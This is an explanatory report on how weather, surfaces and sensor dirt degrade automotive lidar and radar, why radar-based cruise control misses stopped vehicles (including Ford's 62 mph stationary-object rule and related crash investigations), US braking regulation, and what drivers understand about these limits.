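**Spray** from the vehicle ahead behaves like a small bank of fog that moves with the traffic. The lidar can detect the plume, and the plume can hide the vehicle producing it. Spray persists on a wet road after the rain has stopped, so rainfall does not reliably indicate when it is present. The sensors at Cardington were stationary in a field, and their two years of data include no measurements of spray.

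**Dust** produces false points and hides what lies behind it. Researchers cited by Bijelic and colleagues found this when they recorded data in dust, smoke and rain. One of the Ibeo scanners in the fog chamber was a version for combine harvesters, with a modified lens and a tinted cover to cope with dust. It also recorded fewer false points in fog than the standard model, but its nominal range for pale surfaces was 120 metres instead of 200.

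**Exhaust** mostly adds false points. In cold air its water vapour condenses into a cloud behind the tailpipe, and Hahner and colleagues compare the resulting false points to those from fog. The cloud is usually too small to hide much, but it forms where a car in a queue has to measure the distance to the car ahead. Electric cars will gradually remove this problem.

### Surfaces that return too little light or too much

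A lidar can fail to detect an object even in clear air. Dark paint more than halves the clear-air range of the scanner in the table above, but it makes less difference in fog. At a visibility of 40 metres, the calculated range is 22 metres for the brighter surface and 16 metres for the dark one, because the fog is then the main limit on range.

Glass lets most of a lidar's light through, and any echo may come from something behind it. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the sensor may receive nothing from a mirror-like surface that doesn't face it squarely, because the surface sends the light in another direction. If that light hits another object and returns by the same path, the sensor wrongly places the object behind the mirror. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* lists water as another surface that gives missing or unusual echoes.

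Wet surfaces are somewhere between rough and mirror-like. A film of water on a board that faces the sensor can strengthen the echo, as it probably did in the fog chamber. On a surface at a shallow angle to the beam, such as a road, the film directs more of the light away from the car.

Road signs and number plates cause the opposite problem, because their coating sends light straight back to its source. The echo can be so strong that it spills into neighbouring measurements, making the sign appear larger than it is, with a halo of false points. Engineers call this blooming. The same coating is useful in fog. In the chamber, the Ibeo scanners could detect the number plate and the traffic sign at a visibility of 24 metres, but needed 36 metres to detect everything in the scene. Lidar may therefore still detect a car's number plate in fog too thick for it to detect the paintwork.

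All of these effects follow from elementary optics, so an engineer can list them in advance, but their size depends on the angle, the coating and the receiver. Even the nominal ranges that manufacturers advertise are hard to compare because, according to *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025), manufacturers measure them in different ways. The lidar at Cardington has a nominal range of 220 metres. This means that at least three points land on a surface at that distance if it reflects 10% of the light, but three points may be too few for software to recognise a person.

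### Dirt and water on the sensor

Mud, ice or dead insects on a lidar's window block the beam and remove points from part of the field of view. They can stay on the window long after the weather has improved. Fog affects all the lidars on a car at once, but a splash of mud may cover only one.

The remedies include heating elements, water-repellent coatings and wipers, although Smith and colleagues note that cleaning may eventually wear down the surface. Brühl, Ewecker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving* that lidars need such a system, often with washing fluid, whereas radars can work from behind the bumper.

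At Cardington, the lidar, the radar and the camera all took time to recover after the heavy rain ended, probably because the windows and targets were still wet. A rule that restored full speed as soon as the rain stopped would have done so before any of the three sensors had recovered.

### Radar in fog and rain

Car radar waves pass through fog almost undisturbed because they are much longer than the droplets are wide. At 77 gigahertz, the waves are about 4 millimetres long, at least a hundred times the width of fog droplets, which measure 1 to 40 micrometres. Lidar light has a wavelength of roughly one micrometre, about the width of the smaller droplets, so the droplets scatter it strongly.

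For this reason, *FogDrive* left the radar data unchanged when it added fog to its simulated scenes. It found that radar improved vehicle detection at every fog density. This shows the value of a sensor that fog doesn't affect, but it isn't evidence that fog doesn't affect radar, because the study built that assumption into the data.

Real fog weakened the radar echoes at Cardington indirectly. On one morning in March 2022, visibility stayed steadily low from about three o'clock, but the echoes from the targets kept weakening for hours. Fog in the air cannot explain this continued decline, because the fog was not thickening. Smith and colleagues attribute it to water that collected on the sensor and the targets. After the fog cleared, the echoes from targets at 71 and 225 metres recovered, but the echo from one at 175 metres remained weak.

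Heavy rain affects radar directly because raindrops can be several millimetres across, about the same as the radar's wavelength. On 20 October 2022, rain at Cardington peaked at more than 100 millimetres an hour, with some hail, and the echo from a target 175 metres away dropped by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its strength, so the target almost disappeared. Over the whole day, the echo lost about 0.157 decibels for each additional millimetre of rain an hour. At that rate, rain of 10 millimetres an hour weakens the echo by 1.6 decibels, or about 30%, and rain of 50 millimetres an hour reduces it to about a sixth of its strength. Ordinary rain therefore affects radar only slightly, since the echo from a typical target varied by about one decibel even in dry weather.

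The rule applies to that distance. Loss in the air grows with path length, so the same rain would weaken the echo from a vehicle 50 metres ahead far less. Water on the radar's cover causes the same loss at any distance. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a fixed loss of 20 decibels would reduce the radar's range to about a third.

It is less certain how much the water on the cover weakens the signal. The researchers also sent a 77-gigahertz signal across 150 metres of the field, from one weatherproof housing to another. Rain weakened this signal much more than the measured raindrops could explain, and it took longer to recover than the radar did. The signal had to pass through two wet surfaces, which would explain both observations, though reflections from the wet ground may also have contributed.

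Snow and ice on a radar's cover are known to weaken its signal, and Possenti and colleagues include deposits on the cover in their catalogue of radar faults. Liquid water absorbs radar waves much more strongly than ice does, so slush is probably worse than powder snow. The Cardington results contain no figure for either. Brühl and colleagues call radar the only sensor with exceptional robustness to the environment and atmosphere, which is largely right for the air between the car and the obstacle but too generous for a radar with slush on its cover.

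None of this bears on the better-known weakness of radar-based systems, their trouble with stopped vehicles, which occurs in fine weather too.

### Which effects can people foresee?

The four questions from the first section were whether people know the condition, its effect on the sensor and the size of that effect, and whether they can recognise the condition in time. The first gets a yes for everything in this section. The answers to the other three differ:

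| Condition | Is the effect known? | Is its size known in advance? | Can anyone recognise it in time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog, lidar | Yes | Roughly, if the fog is uniform | Usually, but patches come suddenly |
| Rain, lidar | Partly; tests disagree on point counts | Only from tests of the same sensor | Rain yes, its severity less well |
| Snow, lidar | Yes | Poorly | Yes while it falls; build-up on the sensor is harder |
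| Spray, dust, exhaust | Yes | Poorly; each cloud is different | Often only at short notice |
| Dark surfaces | Yes | Yes, for a tested sensor | Rarely; a black car looks normal to the driver |
| Glass, mirrors, reflective signs | Yes | Poorly; it depends on the angle | Rarely |
| Dirt or ice on the lidar | Yes | No; it depends on the deposit | Not by the driver; perhaps by software |
| Fog in the air, radar | Yes | Yes; it is very small | Hardly matters |
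| Heavy rain, radar | Yes | Roughly, from the rain rate | Yes |
| Water or slush on the radar cover | Yes | Poorly | Rarely by the driver |

Physics determines some of these answers for every sensor of a given kind. The factor exp(−2aR) applies to every pulsed lidar, changing the wavelength helps little in dense fog, and fog in the air weakens 77-gigahertz radar signals only a little. Engineers can rely on these limits before the first test drive, and the limits will still apply to new models.

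Other answers apply to only one lidar model. Lidars differ in how many echoes they keep, how they control their lasers, how long their detectors need to recover and how well their windows shed water, and these properties can change with a new version of the same product. Engineers therefore have to measure the sensor they are using, because figures from another lidar are of limited use.

Even when a sensor has been well tested, it can be hard to know what weather it is operating in. At Cardington, five instruments across a 250-metre site could measure the rate of the heaviest rain only to within about 20 millimetres an hour. For the radar target at 175 metres, that uncertainty amounts to about three decibels, or a factor of two in echo strength. A car on the road will usually have a much coarser measurement, such as one from a weather radar.

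Smith and colleagues conclude that it would be very hard to tell from weather measurements alone whether a car is still within its operational design domain. A manufacturer that relied on these measurements would have to set cautious limits at first, keeping its cars off the road in some weather the cars could handle. The car could instead judge the state of its sensors from the sensors' own data.

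## Why do radar-based systems miss stopped vehicles?

Radar can detect a stopped car, contrary to a common explanation for these misses. A car's metal body reflects radio waves as well when parked as when moving, and Brühl and colleagues give a range of more than 200 metres for common modern sensors. But radar also receives echoes from signs, bridges and barriers, and the software that sorts the echoes may discard the car's along with the rest, or keep it with too little confidence to trigger braking.

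A car's response to a stationary radar echo depends largely on its engineers' decisions, so they can know a good deal about these misses in advance. They have far less control over how much light a lidar loses in fog.

### From echo to brakes

Most car radars transmit a signal whose frequency rises steadily for some tens of microseconds, then repeat it. An echo from 150 metres away arrives one microsecond after the signal left. By then the outgoing frequency has risen, and the radar calculates the distance from the difference between the outgoing frequency and the echo's. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz per microsecond, the difference for this echo is 10 megahertz.

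The Doppler shift gives the speed. For a radar of frequency f₀ and an object approaching at speed v, the shift is

Δf = 2vf₀/c

where c is the speed of light. Suppose a car with a 77-gigahertz radar travels at 30 metres per second (67 mph or 108 km/h) towards a stopped car. The shift is 2 × 30 × 77,000,000,000 / 300,000,000 = 15,400 hertz, or 15.4 kilohertz. This is tiny next to 10 megahertz, so the radar has to compare the echoes of many successive sweeps to measure it.

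Noise and the road surface produce small peaks throughout the received signal. To pick out real objects, the software compares each peak with the average level around it and keeps those that exceed this level by a set factor. Engineers call this method "constant false alarm rate" because the threshold rises and falls with the background. A stopped car usually passes this test easily, but weaker reflectors may not. Brühl and colleagues note that the usual radar applications keep only strong reflections, losing weak ones in return for fewer false detections. They consider such filtering inadequate where a manufacturer must guarantee very low failure rates.

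Next, the software accounts for the car's own speed, v. A stationary object straight ahead approaches at v, while one at an angle θ to the direction of travel approaches at v cos θ. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, a stationary object 20 degrees to the side approaches at 28.2 metres per second. If an echo's measured speed matches the value for its direction, the software labels the object stationary. A vehicle ahead travelling at 25 metres per second approaches at only 5 metres per second and gives a Doppler shift of 2.6 kilohertz, so the software can distinguish it from stationary objects.

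Designs differ in how they handle stationary echoes. *Dynamic Clutter Removal* (2024), from the chip maker Texas Instruments, describes an optional filter for a car's rear blind-spot radar. On a plot of speed against direction, all the stationary points lie along one curve. The software calculates this curve from echoes off the road just behind the car, removes every point close to it, and passes the rest to the tracker, which links detections from one scan to the next. This step would remove a parked car. That is sensible for a blind-spot monitor, which only needs to detect moving vehicles, and the software can still save the discarded points and show them on a screen.

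Software for a forward-facing radar has to filter stationary echoes less aggressively, because one of them may be a stopped car in the lane. If the radar tracked a car while it was moving, the software can keep classifying it as a vehicle after it stops. A car that braked within the radar's range at the end of a queue is therefore much easier to identify than one that broke down ten minutes earlier, because the radar has only ever measured the second car with the same Doppler shift as the scenery.

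### Telling a car from a sign

Suppose a stopped car and an overhead sign are both 150 metres ahead of the car travelling at 30 metres per second, and the sign is five metres higher than the radar. The sign is then 1.9 degrees above the horizontal. It approaches at 30 × cos 1.9°, or about 29.98 metres per second, so its Doppler shift is also 15.4 kilohertz. The approach speeds of the sign and the stopped car differ by less than 0.02 metres per second, which is less than the accuracy of about 0.05 metres per second that Brühl and colleagues give for common sensors. The radar therefore can't separate the sign from the stopped car by distance or speed, the two things it measures best.

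Radar has to separate stationary objects at the same distance by their direction. At 150 metres, a beam 4 degrees wide spreads to 2 × 150 × tan 2°, or about 10.5 metres, which covers nearly three lanes of about 3.7 metres each. A stopped car in the lane, a broken-down lorry on the hard shoulder and a barrier post may all contribute to the same echo. If one of them were moving, its Doppler shift would distinguish it from the others, which is why the same radar can follow moving traffic well.

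Height is even harder for radar to measure. Many car radars have most of their antennas side by side, with few or none at different heights, because the lane a vehicle is in matters more often than its height. Two or three rows of antennas can be enough to estimate the height of an isolated object. But the road reflects part of the signal like a mirror, and the mixture of direct and reflected echoes can give the wrong height. Echo strength is also a poor guide to whether an object is a car, because steel bridges and gantries return strong echoes too.

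Most of these difficulties shrink as the car gets closer. At 50 metres the beam is 3.5 metres wide, and the sign is 5.7 degrees above the horizontal. The sign approaches 0.15 metres per second more slowly than the stopped car, a difference the radar could measure if the moving car measured its own speed to within half a per cent. The sign is also leaving a narrow beam, so its echo may fade while the stopped car's echo becomes stronger.

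Whether the software can wait that long depends on how hard the car is going to brake. Adaptive cruise control normally brakes gently, and therefore has to decide early, when the beam is at its widest. Emergency braking can decide much later. The table assumes 3 metres per second squared for gentle braking and 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared), after a delay of 0.2 seconds, for emergency braking on a dry road:

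| Speed | Distance needed, gentle braking | Width of a 4° beam there | Distance needed, emergency braking | Width of a 4° beam there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 mph | 67 m | 4.7 m | 25 m | 1.7 m |
| 62 mph | 128 m | 8.9 m | 45 m | 3.1 m |
| 67 mph | 150 m | 10.5 m | 52 m | 3.6 m |
| 75 mph | 187 m | 13.1 m | 64 m | 4.5 m |

Cruise control has to pick out a stopped car while there is still room to brake. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and so does the width of the radar beam at that distance, from little more than one lane at 45 mph to more than three lanes at 75 mph.

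### A hundred false alarms for every stopped car

Radar receives far more echoes from harmless roadside metal than from stopped cars in the lane, so even a low error rate can cause mostly false braking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar receives a million harmless stationary echoes for each real stopped car in its path, and that the software mistakes one in 10,000 of those echoes for an obstacle. The system would brake falsely 100 times for every real stopped car, so about 99% of its brakings would be unnecessary even if it never missed one. Reducing this to one false braking per real obstacle would require an error rate of one in a million.

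In a car with adaptive cruise control, the driver is supposed to be watching the road and would usually brake for a stopped car anyway. If drivers would stop in time in 99 of 100 cases, the system prevents only one crash for every 100 stopped cars it encounters, and it brakes falsely 10,000 times in the process. A crash at motorway speed is much worse than 100 false brakings, but some of the 10,000 would cause rear-end crashes, and many drivers would switch the function off.

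The calculation therefore depends on whether the driver is watching the road. If nobody is watching, the system prevents a crash every time it brakes for a stopped car, and the number of false brakings per crash prevented falls from 10,000 to 100. A rule that makes sense for cruise control with an attentive driver may be a bad one for a system that also steers and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

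Engineers can reduce false braking while still detecting some stopped vehicles. They can wait for the echo to persist over more scans, but a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres in each half-second of waiting. They can require a camera to confirm the object. Or they can set a speed above which the system ignores stationary objects. Above that speed, the system avoids false alarms at long range but also ignores every stopped vehicle.

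### Ford's rule for stationary vehicles

BlueCruise uses the adaptive cruise control in Ford's Mustang Mach-E to set the car's speed. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford designed the cruise control to suppress any response to reported stationary objects when the car approaches them at 62 mph or more. The NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph. Both agencies got their information from Ford, and neither explains the difference.

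Here, "stationary" describes only vehicles that the car's sensors have never detected moving. Above the limit, the cruise control can therefore still slow down for a car that it followed until that car stopped. Below the limit, it may respond to stationary vehicles, but only if it detects a hazard with sufficient confidence. It may also fail to slow down during a sudden lane change, with a threshold that depends on distance, speed and how fast the car is turning.

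Ford attributes the limit to the risk of false detections at long range, an explanation that fits the geometry in the table. Its representatives told the NTSB they believed its approach to this risk was consistent with the rest of the industry. If they are right, other manufacturers' cars have comparable limits, though the exact speeds may differ.

The combination with BlueCruise is harder to defend. Drivers could use this hands-free mode at up to 80 mph on approved motorways, but between the limit and 80 mph, Ford had programmed the cruise control never to slow down for a vehicle already stopped in the lane. Only the automatic emergency braking could still respond, and drivers could switch it off and still use BlueCruise.

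The emergency braking had no such speed limit, but it needed high confidence from radar and camera together. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed at night. Ford's engineers could say exactly when the cruise control would ignore a stopped vehicle, because its limit was programmed, but the emergency braking depended on how well the sensors performed, so they could only list circumstances that made a miss likely.

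In one of the two crashes that the NTSB investigated, a Ford hit a stopped car in Philadelphia at about 72 mph. Two seconds before impact, the Ford's sensors had registered a moving vehicle leaving the lane. The stopped car appears in the recorded data only 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 49 feet (15 metres). The camera had not detected a threat, so the NTSB thinks the radar detected the car. The system did not classify the detection as certain enough to brake, and it requested a warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

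By that point, trusting the radar would have made little difference. Stopping from 71 mph takes nearly 60 metres even with full emergency braking, and a car that began braking 15 metres away would still have hit at roughly 65 mph. The useful chance to brake had come more than a second earlier. No one can tell whether the radar was already receiving an echo then, because the sensors tracked several objects but the module recorded only the vehicle the software had selected to follow, and only for the last two seconds.

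In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of about 129,000 Mach-Es to an engineering analysis. Besides the two fatal crashes, it had found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two of these four involved other Ford models, with a hands-on system that uses the same kind of cruise control. NHTSA had also collected 2,004 reports that didn't involve a crash, and it noticed a trend of drivers complaining that the cruise control had not slowed down for a stopped or slow vehicle and that they or the emergency braking system had to brake hard. The rule for stationary objects doesn't apply to slow vehicles, so it cannot explain all of these complaints.

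### What the manuals warned of

Tesla and Ford described similar weaknesses to their customers in very different ways. Tesla warned owners of the model that crashed in Culver City that it might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph. Tesla did not say how often this would happen, but it correctly identified the situation in which it could.

In the manual for the 2022 Mach-E, Ford told drivers that the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system. Ford also wrote that the emergency braking and collision warning systems could detect both moving and stationary vehicles at up to the car's maximum speed, but listed conditions that could degrade performance, including "vehicles at night without tail lights". The NTSB calls this information somewhat conflicting and says it is unclear whether anyone should have expected the systems to act in time in the two crashes.

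A driver who read both manuals carefully would have trusted the Tesla less than the Ford when approaching a stopped vehicle at 70 mph, even though Ford was the company with a definite rule against responding to one. Ford could easily have corrected this impression, at least for drivers who read the manual, by adding one sentence about the rule.

### Better radar and other sensors

The most direct remedy is a narrower beam. A radar with antennas in a row, spaced half a wavelength apart, can resolve angles down to roughly 2/N radians, where N is the number of antenna positions. A resolution of 4 degrees requires about 29 positions, and 1 degree requires about 115. At 77 gigahertz, half a wavelength is just under 2 millimetres, so the 29-position row is less than 6 centimetres long and the 115-position row is about 22 centimetres long. With 1-degree resolution, the beam is 2.6 metres wide at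 a distance of 150 metres, which is narrower than a lane.

Measuring height requires a column of antennas as well as a row. To separate the sign in the example from a car beneath it at 150 metres, the radar has to resolve 1.9 degrees vertically, which takes about 60 antenna positions. Filling a grid of 115 by 60 would take 6,900. Designers of imaging radar, which measures height as well as distance, speed and horizontal direction, use two methods to reduce the number of antennas. They combine transmitters and receivers so that each pair acts as a separate antenna position, which gives 192 positions from 12 transmitters and 16 receivers. They also spread these positions over a larger area with gaps between them, and fill the gaps by calculation. Because of the gaps, a strong echo from one direction can produce weak false echoes in others.

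Imaging radar addresses the cause of these misses because it can place a stationary echo in a particular lane and at a particular height. Its designers can therefore lower the threshold for braking without causing many false alarms from bridges. Reflections from the road remain a problem, and imaging radar does not help with a flat steel plate or a low kerb, where the difference in height is a few centimetres.

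Brühl and colleagues regard cameras and conventional radar as a promising pair because the camera makes up for the radar's weakness at measuring direction and classifying objects. How much this helps with stopped vehicles depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose the invented radar, which raises 100 false alarms for each real stopped car, is paired with a camera that wrongly confirms one harmless object in 100. If the car brakes only when both agree, and their errors are independent, false brakings fall from 100 to one for each real stopped car.

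Suppose the camera recognises 95% of stopped cars by day but only 50% at night. A system that brakes only when both sensors detect a car then misses half of the stopped cars at night, even if the radar detects all of them. Radar works as well in darkness as in daylight, but requiring the camera to detect the car too removes that advantage. If either sensor alone could trigger the brakes, the system would no longer miss those cars, but all the false alarms would return. Ford's emergency braking was closer to requiring both sensors, and both fatal crashes happened at night.

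Lidar provides a better cross-check for stopped vehicles because it does not need motion to separate an object from the background, and it measures height directly. If its beams are 0.1 degrees apart, the points on a surface 150 metres away are about 26 centimetres apart, which is fine enough to distinguish a car from a sign above it. In fog, however, a car's lidar may detect nothing beyond 40 metres, while its radar receives the echo but cannot identify the source.

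Software can also learn to interpret radar better. Brühl and colleagues describe a neural network that finds the free space around a car from half a second of radar points. It corrects the points for the car's movement and places them on a map seen from above. The network learned from boxes that people had drawn around objects in lidar data. Such a network can use the pattern of many weak points, whereas an older filter would look at each one separately. However, collecting half a second of points uses up some of the time the method gains, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time.

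Learned methods may well miss fewer stopped vehicles than a fixed rule, but the rule's misses are easier to predict. An engineer can state that "the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 62 mph," and a driver can remember it. Brühl and colleagues warn that machine learning for such tasks is a black box and gives no measure of how uncertain its decisions are. A manufacturer that replaces the rule with a network may get a safer car whose remaining misses are harder to describe. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, this tradeoff is worthwhile if the number of misses falls far enough, and it could fall a lot because the rule misses every stationary vehicle above a certain speed.

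### What US law will require

Automatic emergency braking is already nearly universal in new American cars. In December 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, announced that 20 manufacturers had met a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms) (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026). But the promise does not mean that the braking works at motorway speed.

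None of the tests that the 2022 Mach-E passed had it approach a stopped vehicle at more than 50 mph. For a stopped vehicle, the US government's rating programme tested emergency braking at no more than 25 mph and collision warnings at no more than 45 mph. The IIHS also tested at no more than 25 mph, and raised its test speed to 43 mph only in April 2025. The European programme, Euro NCAP, went up to 50 mph. It also tests cars using cruise control at up to 56 mph, with a vehicle in front that moves aside to reveal another, but the revealed vehicle is moving. The NTSB was therefore not surprised that a car with good results in these tests failed at more than 70 mph.

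In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a federal standard, FMVSS 127, to close this gap. The agency expected it to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to a summary by three lawyers, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The lawyers and the NTSB both describe the standard as requiring cars to avoid a collision with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to apply the brakes automatically at up to 90 mph.

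*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the continuously updated eCFR, requires a car to avoid a stopped vehicle without the driver's help in tests at 10 to 80 km/h (6 to 50 mph). In the tests at 70 to 100 km/h, a driver or a machine presses the brake one second after the warning. A car could therefore pass all of these tests and still hit a stopped vehicle at 97 km/h (60 mph) if its driver did nothing. Above 100 km/h, the system must brake, but the standard sets no minimum speed reduction.

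Braking can greatly reduce the risk of serious injury even when the car can't stop in time. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began to brake at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It cites a study of American crashes in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

The test conditions remove most of what makes stopped vehicles difficult for radar. The track has no signs, bridges or gantries over it, and no other stationary objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path. The car approaches in a straight line with the stopped vehicle in view for at least five seconds, so the test does not cover a vehicle that comes into view from behind another car at the last moment, as in Culver City. There is no rain or fog, and only the tests with pedestrians include darkness. The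 NTSB writes that the requirements also apply at night, which is true of the general duty to brake but not of the tests in which the car has to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle.

The standard also limits false braking. One test checks a well-known source of false alarms by having the car drive over a steel plate like those that cover holes in the road. The car must not brake more than 0.25 g harder than the driver does. A system tuned to pass on an empty track might still brake for bridges on the motorway, and the manufacturer would have to discover this itself. Other provisions require a warning light when dirt on a sensor degrades the system, and forbid an off switch for ordinary drivers. The standard does not require adaptive cruise control itself to respond to stopped vehicles, as long as the car brakes in the end.

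Carmakers opposed the standard. NHTSA made small corrections to it in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) but rejected their other requests. Their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, then asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. Harris and colleagues report that the Alliance's president had predicted it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

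The deadline for most manufacturers is 1 September 2029, but it may well change. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, made on 24 November 2026, to move the date to September 2031. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

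NHTSA's main argument for the delay is that the technology has improved more slowly than the agency expected. In its preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement doesn't include pass rates or model names, or separate results for stopped and moving vehicles. In 2023 the agency was more hopeful, citing its 2020 research as evidence that tests at higher speeds were practicable. It is now asking manufacturers and the public for data on how often these systems brake when they don't need to, and how dangerous that is.

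## Do drivers know where these systems fail?

Most owners of adaptive cruise control know roughly what it does, but many are wrong or unsure about when it fails. Owning the system does little to correct this, and drivers learn almost nothing from everyday driving about how it responds to stopped vehicles.

### What owners know

In the newest large survey, *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) at the University of Iowa questioned 3,466 American drivers in August and September 2025. They did the survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by the American motoring association AAA. The drivers marked 16 statements about adaptive cruise control as true or false. One was that it "provides full braking power when a frontal crash is imminent", which is false because automatic emergency braking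 does that. Liu and Hiraoka (2018) point out in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* that the two systems are easy to confuse because both slow the car for something ahead.

People who bought their cars new judged 64.7% of the statements correctly on average, and people who bought used cars judged 65.1% correctly. Guessing would give 50%. A driver who knew the answers for 30% of the statements and guessed the rest would score 65% on average.

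Of the buyers whose cars had adaptive cruise control, 31% did not know whether it worked in stop-and-go traffic. Yet 44% of the new-car buyers and 38% of the used-car buyers felt they understood it well enough to use a similar system in another car. That confidence is risky because the speed above which a system ignores stationary vehicles can differ between makes.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Older drivers and people without a college education were underrepresented, so the scores may not hold for American drivers as a whole.

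Owners of driver assistance systems know little more about them than other people do. *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2021) surveyed 102 owners and 262 non-owners who had never driven with the systems. According to Mason and colleagues, the two groups knew about the same amount. In a second paper from the same year, DeGuzman and Donmez reported that owners scored an average of 52% on adaptive cruise control and non-owners 47%, with no real difference in what they knew about its limits.

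Earlier surveys found similar gaps. *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, 2018) cites a 2008 survey of 370 owners of adaptive cruise control in which 72% were unaware of some important limits. In a 2012 survey of 130 Volvo owners, nearly 30% knew of no limits. McDonald and colleagues surveyed 1,212 owners of cars from the 2016 and 2017 model years. A fact sheet from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports that a third of those with automatic emergency braking did not realise that dirt, ice or snow could block its sensors. *Drivers rely too heavily on new vehicle safety tech, AAA research finds* (PropertyCasualty360, 2018) reported that about one owner in six did not know whether the car had emergency braking.

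None of these percentages is specific to stopped vehicles. The nearest evidence is the complaints NHTSA collected from Ford drivers whose cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle. People rarely complain about something they expected, so some owners evidently thought the car would respond, but complaints can't show how many.

### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems of Chemnitz University of Technology published an experiment in 2013 that tested how a warning affects drivers over time. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes it in detail. Beggiato and Krems selected 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups of 17. Everyone drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using the same adaptive cruise control. The groups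 differed only in the description they received beforehand.

The participants also worked on a visual task during each drive. Beggiato and Krems counted how often they completed it, assuming that drivers who expect trouble spend less time on such a task.

| Description | Trust and acceptance over three drives | Work on the visual task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, including the problems that would occur | Grew steadily | Drivers cut back when a known problem was likely |
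| Incomplete, with no problems mentioned | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers cut back only after they had met a problem |
| Wrong, including problems that never occurred | Started lower, then grew | Drivers were less wary of the imaginary problems by the second drive |

All three groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group. The drivers who had heard nothing about problems therefore learned about them by experiencing them. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a motorway the first encounter may end in a crash.

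The cruise control failed in the same situations for everyone, but only the drivers who had not expected the failures lost trust in it. Even exaggerated warnings lowered trust only at first. Manufacturers that worry about putting customers off therefore seem to lose little by describing the system honestly, at least over three drives.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed this up on real roads in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. Fifteen drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control read the relevant part of the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times within two months. They did most of their learning on the first drive. Learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth, or about 185 km and three and a half hours of driving. But limits they had read about and never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models.

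### Why warnings fade

The warnings that faded from drivers' minds in the simulator were false, so the drivers were right to drop them. But true warnings also faded on the road. A driver who never encounters a problem cannot tell whether the warning about it was wrong or the problem is rare.

Knowledge of a system's limits can fade after a single drive. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues studied 29 first-time users of Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. The participants answered questions about the system before learning about it, after a short video, and again after a drive on a German motorway. Their answers became more accurate at each step, but after the drive their knowledge was less complete than it had been after the video, particularly about limits they had not encountered.

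Forgetting probably explains much of this, since people tend to remember what they use. But drivers can also have sensible grounds for discounting a warning, even a true one. Suppose a driver thinks two explanations for a warning are equally likely: the system fails in one of every 50 situations of the kind described, or the manufacturer's lawyers added the warning for a problem that never happens. After 50 such situations without a failure, the driver should put the chance that the warning is real at 27%, and after 100, at 12%.

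### Why the stopped vehicle is harder to guess than fog

In a queue, many cruise control systems follow the car in front until it stops. This depends on the radar having tracked that car while it was moving, but nothing tells the driver so. Drivers may therefore conclude from everyday experience that cruise control brakes for any stopped car.

A hypothetical commuter's car follows another vehicle to a halt ten times a day, 250 days a year, which makes 2,500 successful stops. Perhaps twice that year, the commuter comes up behind a vehicle that was already stationary. A careful driver brakes both times and so never learns whether the car would have braked on its own, though a careless driver may find out by crashing.

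*Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka, 2019) tested ten drivers in a simulator on a scenario close to the Culver City crash. In the first two drives, each about 20 minutes long, the cruise control handled every vehicle that cut in or changed lanes. At the end of a third drive, a trailer ahead swerved to avoid a stopped vehicle, a situation the cruise control could not handle. Five drivers hit the stopped vehicle. Eight of the ten drivers had reported trusting the system completely more than 84% of the time. The other two rarely trusted it completely, and both avoided the crash. The study had few participants and no group that skipped the two easy drives, so it can't show how much those drives contributed to the crashes.

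A speed limit like Ford's is also hard to discover by driving. McDonald and colleagues describe a simulator study of a lane departure warning that worked only above a minimum speed. After five trials at varying speeds, 20 of the 24 drivers still believed it worked at any speed. By the same reasoning, a Ford driver whose car has slowed for a stationary vehicle at 50 mph would expect it to do the same at 70.

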